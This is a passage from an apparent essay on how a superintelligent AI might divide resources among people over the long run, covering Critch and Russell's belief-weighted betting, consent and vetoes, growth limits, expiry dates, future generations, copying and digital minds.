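A package for the long run must also deal with people who expect different futures. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a robot that will divide a cake between two people, here called Ana and Ben. Half the cake is worth 20 to each of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Ana is 90% sure it will be red and Ben is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot promises the whole cake to whoever guesses the colour correctly, each expects to get 0.9 × 30 = 27 on average, so both should prefer this bet to an equal split.

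Critch and Russell prove that, in general, if people still disagree after hearing each other out, a Pareto-optimal plan must give more weight over time to those whose predictions turn out better. Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, so if the cake is red, Ana ends up with nine times Ben's weight.

Over a long future, such bets could ruin somebody. Suppose Ana and Ben divide 1,000 units, with logarithmic utility and equal weights at first. They bet on a series of events, each of which she thinks has a 60% chance and he thinks has a 40% chance, and all of them happen. After ten events, her weight is 58 times his and his share has fallen to 17. After twenty, his share is 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 he had before the AI existed. He agreed to the package because he expected to win. A guaranteed minimum would protect him, though it would make the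 bet slightly less attractive to both when they signed.

By then Ben would like to withdraw. If the AI needs continuing consent, he can veto the payment to Ana. She would have known that from the start, so the package was never worth much to her. If his signature binds him, the AI will carry out the whole plan over his objections. A single package can therefore cover the whole future only if people give up their vetoes when they sign it.

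### More growth

Another reply is to keep enlarging the total, so that the world never stays on a frontier for long. If the total Ana and Ben share grows from 1,000 to 2,000, many new divisions benefit them both. To avoid negotiating again each time, they could agree once on a proportional rule for all future growth, which would give the same result however many steps the growth took.

But physical growth can't continue for very long over the timescales these writers have in mind. At 1% a year, an economy would multiply by the number of atoms in the observable universe in less than 19,000 years. People could keep finding better uses for the same matter after that, but the AI would eventually have to divide something close to a fixed stock. Growth also doesn't help with the fork. As people become richer and more capable, those who hold each view can pursue their own ideal further, and the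 hedonist's next project will appeal less to anybody else.

### Leaving later choices open

People could instead settle only what they agree on now and, as Buchanan and Tullock expected, agree unanimously to decide the rest by smaller majorities. Buchanan argued in his Nobel address, which Munger and Vanberg quote, that people reach such agreement more easily when a rule will last for many years, because they can't tell how it will affect them over so many decisions.

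Dziuda and Loeper's model supports lowering the threshold. Requiring fewer votes makes a change easier to pass and reduces each voter's fear of getting stuck with it. In some cases this fear is so damaging that each party would rather let the other decide alone than have both keep their vetoes. But people who won't compromise on a view have little reason to let a future majority decide the issue, and because the first vote must be unanimous, they can refuse to.

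Expiry dates are a milder solution. If the gate in the sluice example reopened automatically at the end of every year, Ben could agree to shut it in a dry year without worrying about the next eight, and both would gain. Dziuda and Loeper find that returning to a fixed default improves welfare under fairly mild conditions. Governments occasionally use expiry dates. Britain's income tax lapses unless Parliament renews it each year, and the American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 had ten-year limits.

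An expiry date works only if the parties can return to a default when the agreement ends. They could reopen a gate, for example, but they couldn't return to a world without superintelligence after people had lived for three centuries with its medicines and moved to other planets. The choice of default also favours some parties over others. Ben would prefer a gate that reopens every year, and Ana would prefer one that shuts. Expiry dates therefore seem most useful for small, reversible decisions, where the parties can see roughly what they would lose under each default. The decisions that matter most for the long run, such as who gets distant galaxies, may be the hardest to undo.

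### People who come later

Buchanan begins his chapter by admitting that his theory of the social contract applies only to a community whose members live forever. People may feel bound by a contract they agreed to, but their children never agreed to it. In his made-up example, if 0.001% of behaviour breaks the rules in the first generation, the share might rise to 0.01% in the next, because the heirs feel less obligation and some of them could expect better terms from a new contract.

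About 130 million people are born each year. If the first settlement had allocated all property, each newcomer would arrive with a veto but no property. The veto would stop others from making things worse for them, but it wouldn't get them a share, because existing owners could veto any transfer. Their strongest complaint would be that a unanimous vote had divided the world before they could vote. It would be a poor defence of any particular division to reply that the newcomers are better off than if they had never existed, because that would be true of almost any life worth living, however small its share.

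The first voters could reserve some resources for later people. After a thousandfold expansion, setting aside half of everything would reduce each present person's gain in utility from ln(1000), or 6.9, to ln(500), or 6.2. Most people might accept that, particularly if they expect to have children. But the reserve would be hard to protect. If present people later proposed to divide it among themselves, everyone with a vote would gain, and the plan would pass as a Pareto improvement unless at least one of them cared enough about future people to refuse.

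If a settlement gives equal shares to everyone who exists, people could gain more by copying themselves, though this would not strengthen their veto, since one vote is already enough to block a plan. If Ana made nine copies of herself before the division, she and her copies would receive ten shares to Ben's one. The settlement would have to specify in advance who can create new members and whose share will support them.

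Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could also design digital minds that never complain and that enjoy servitude, even though it might be bad. Giving such minds a vote would do little to protect them, because their makers would already have decided how the minds would vote.
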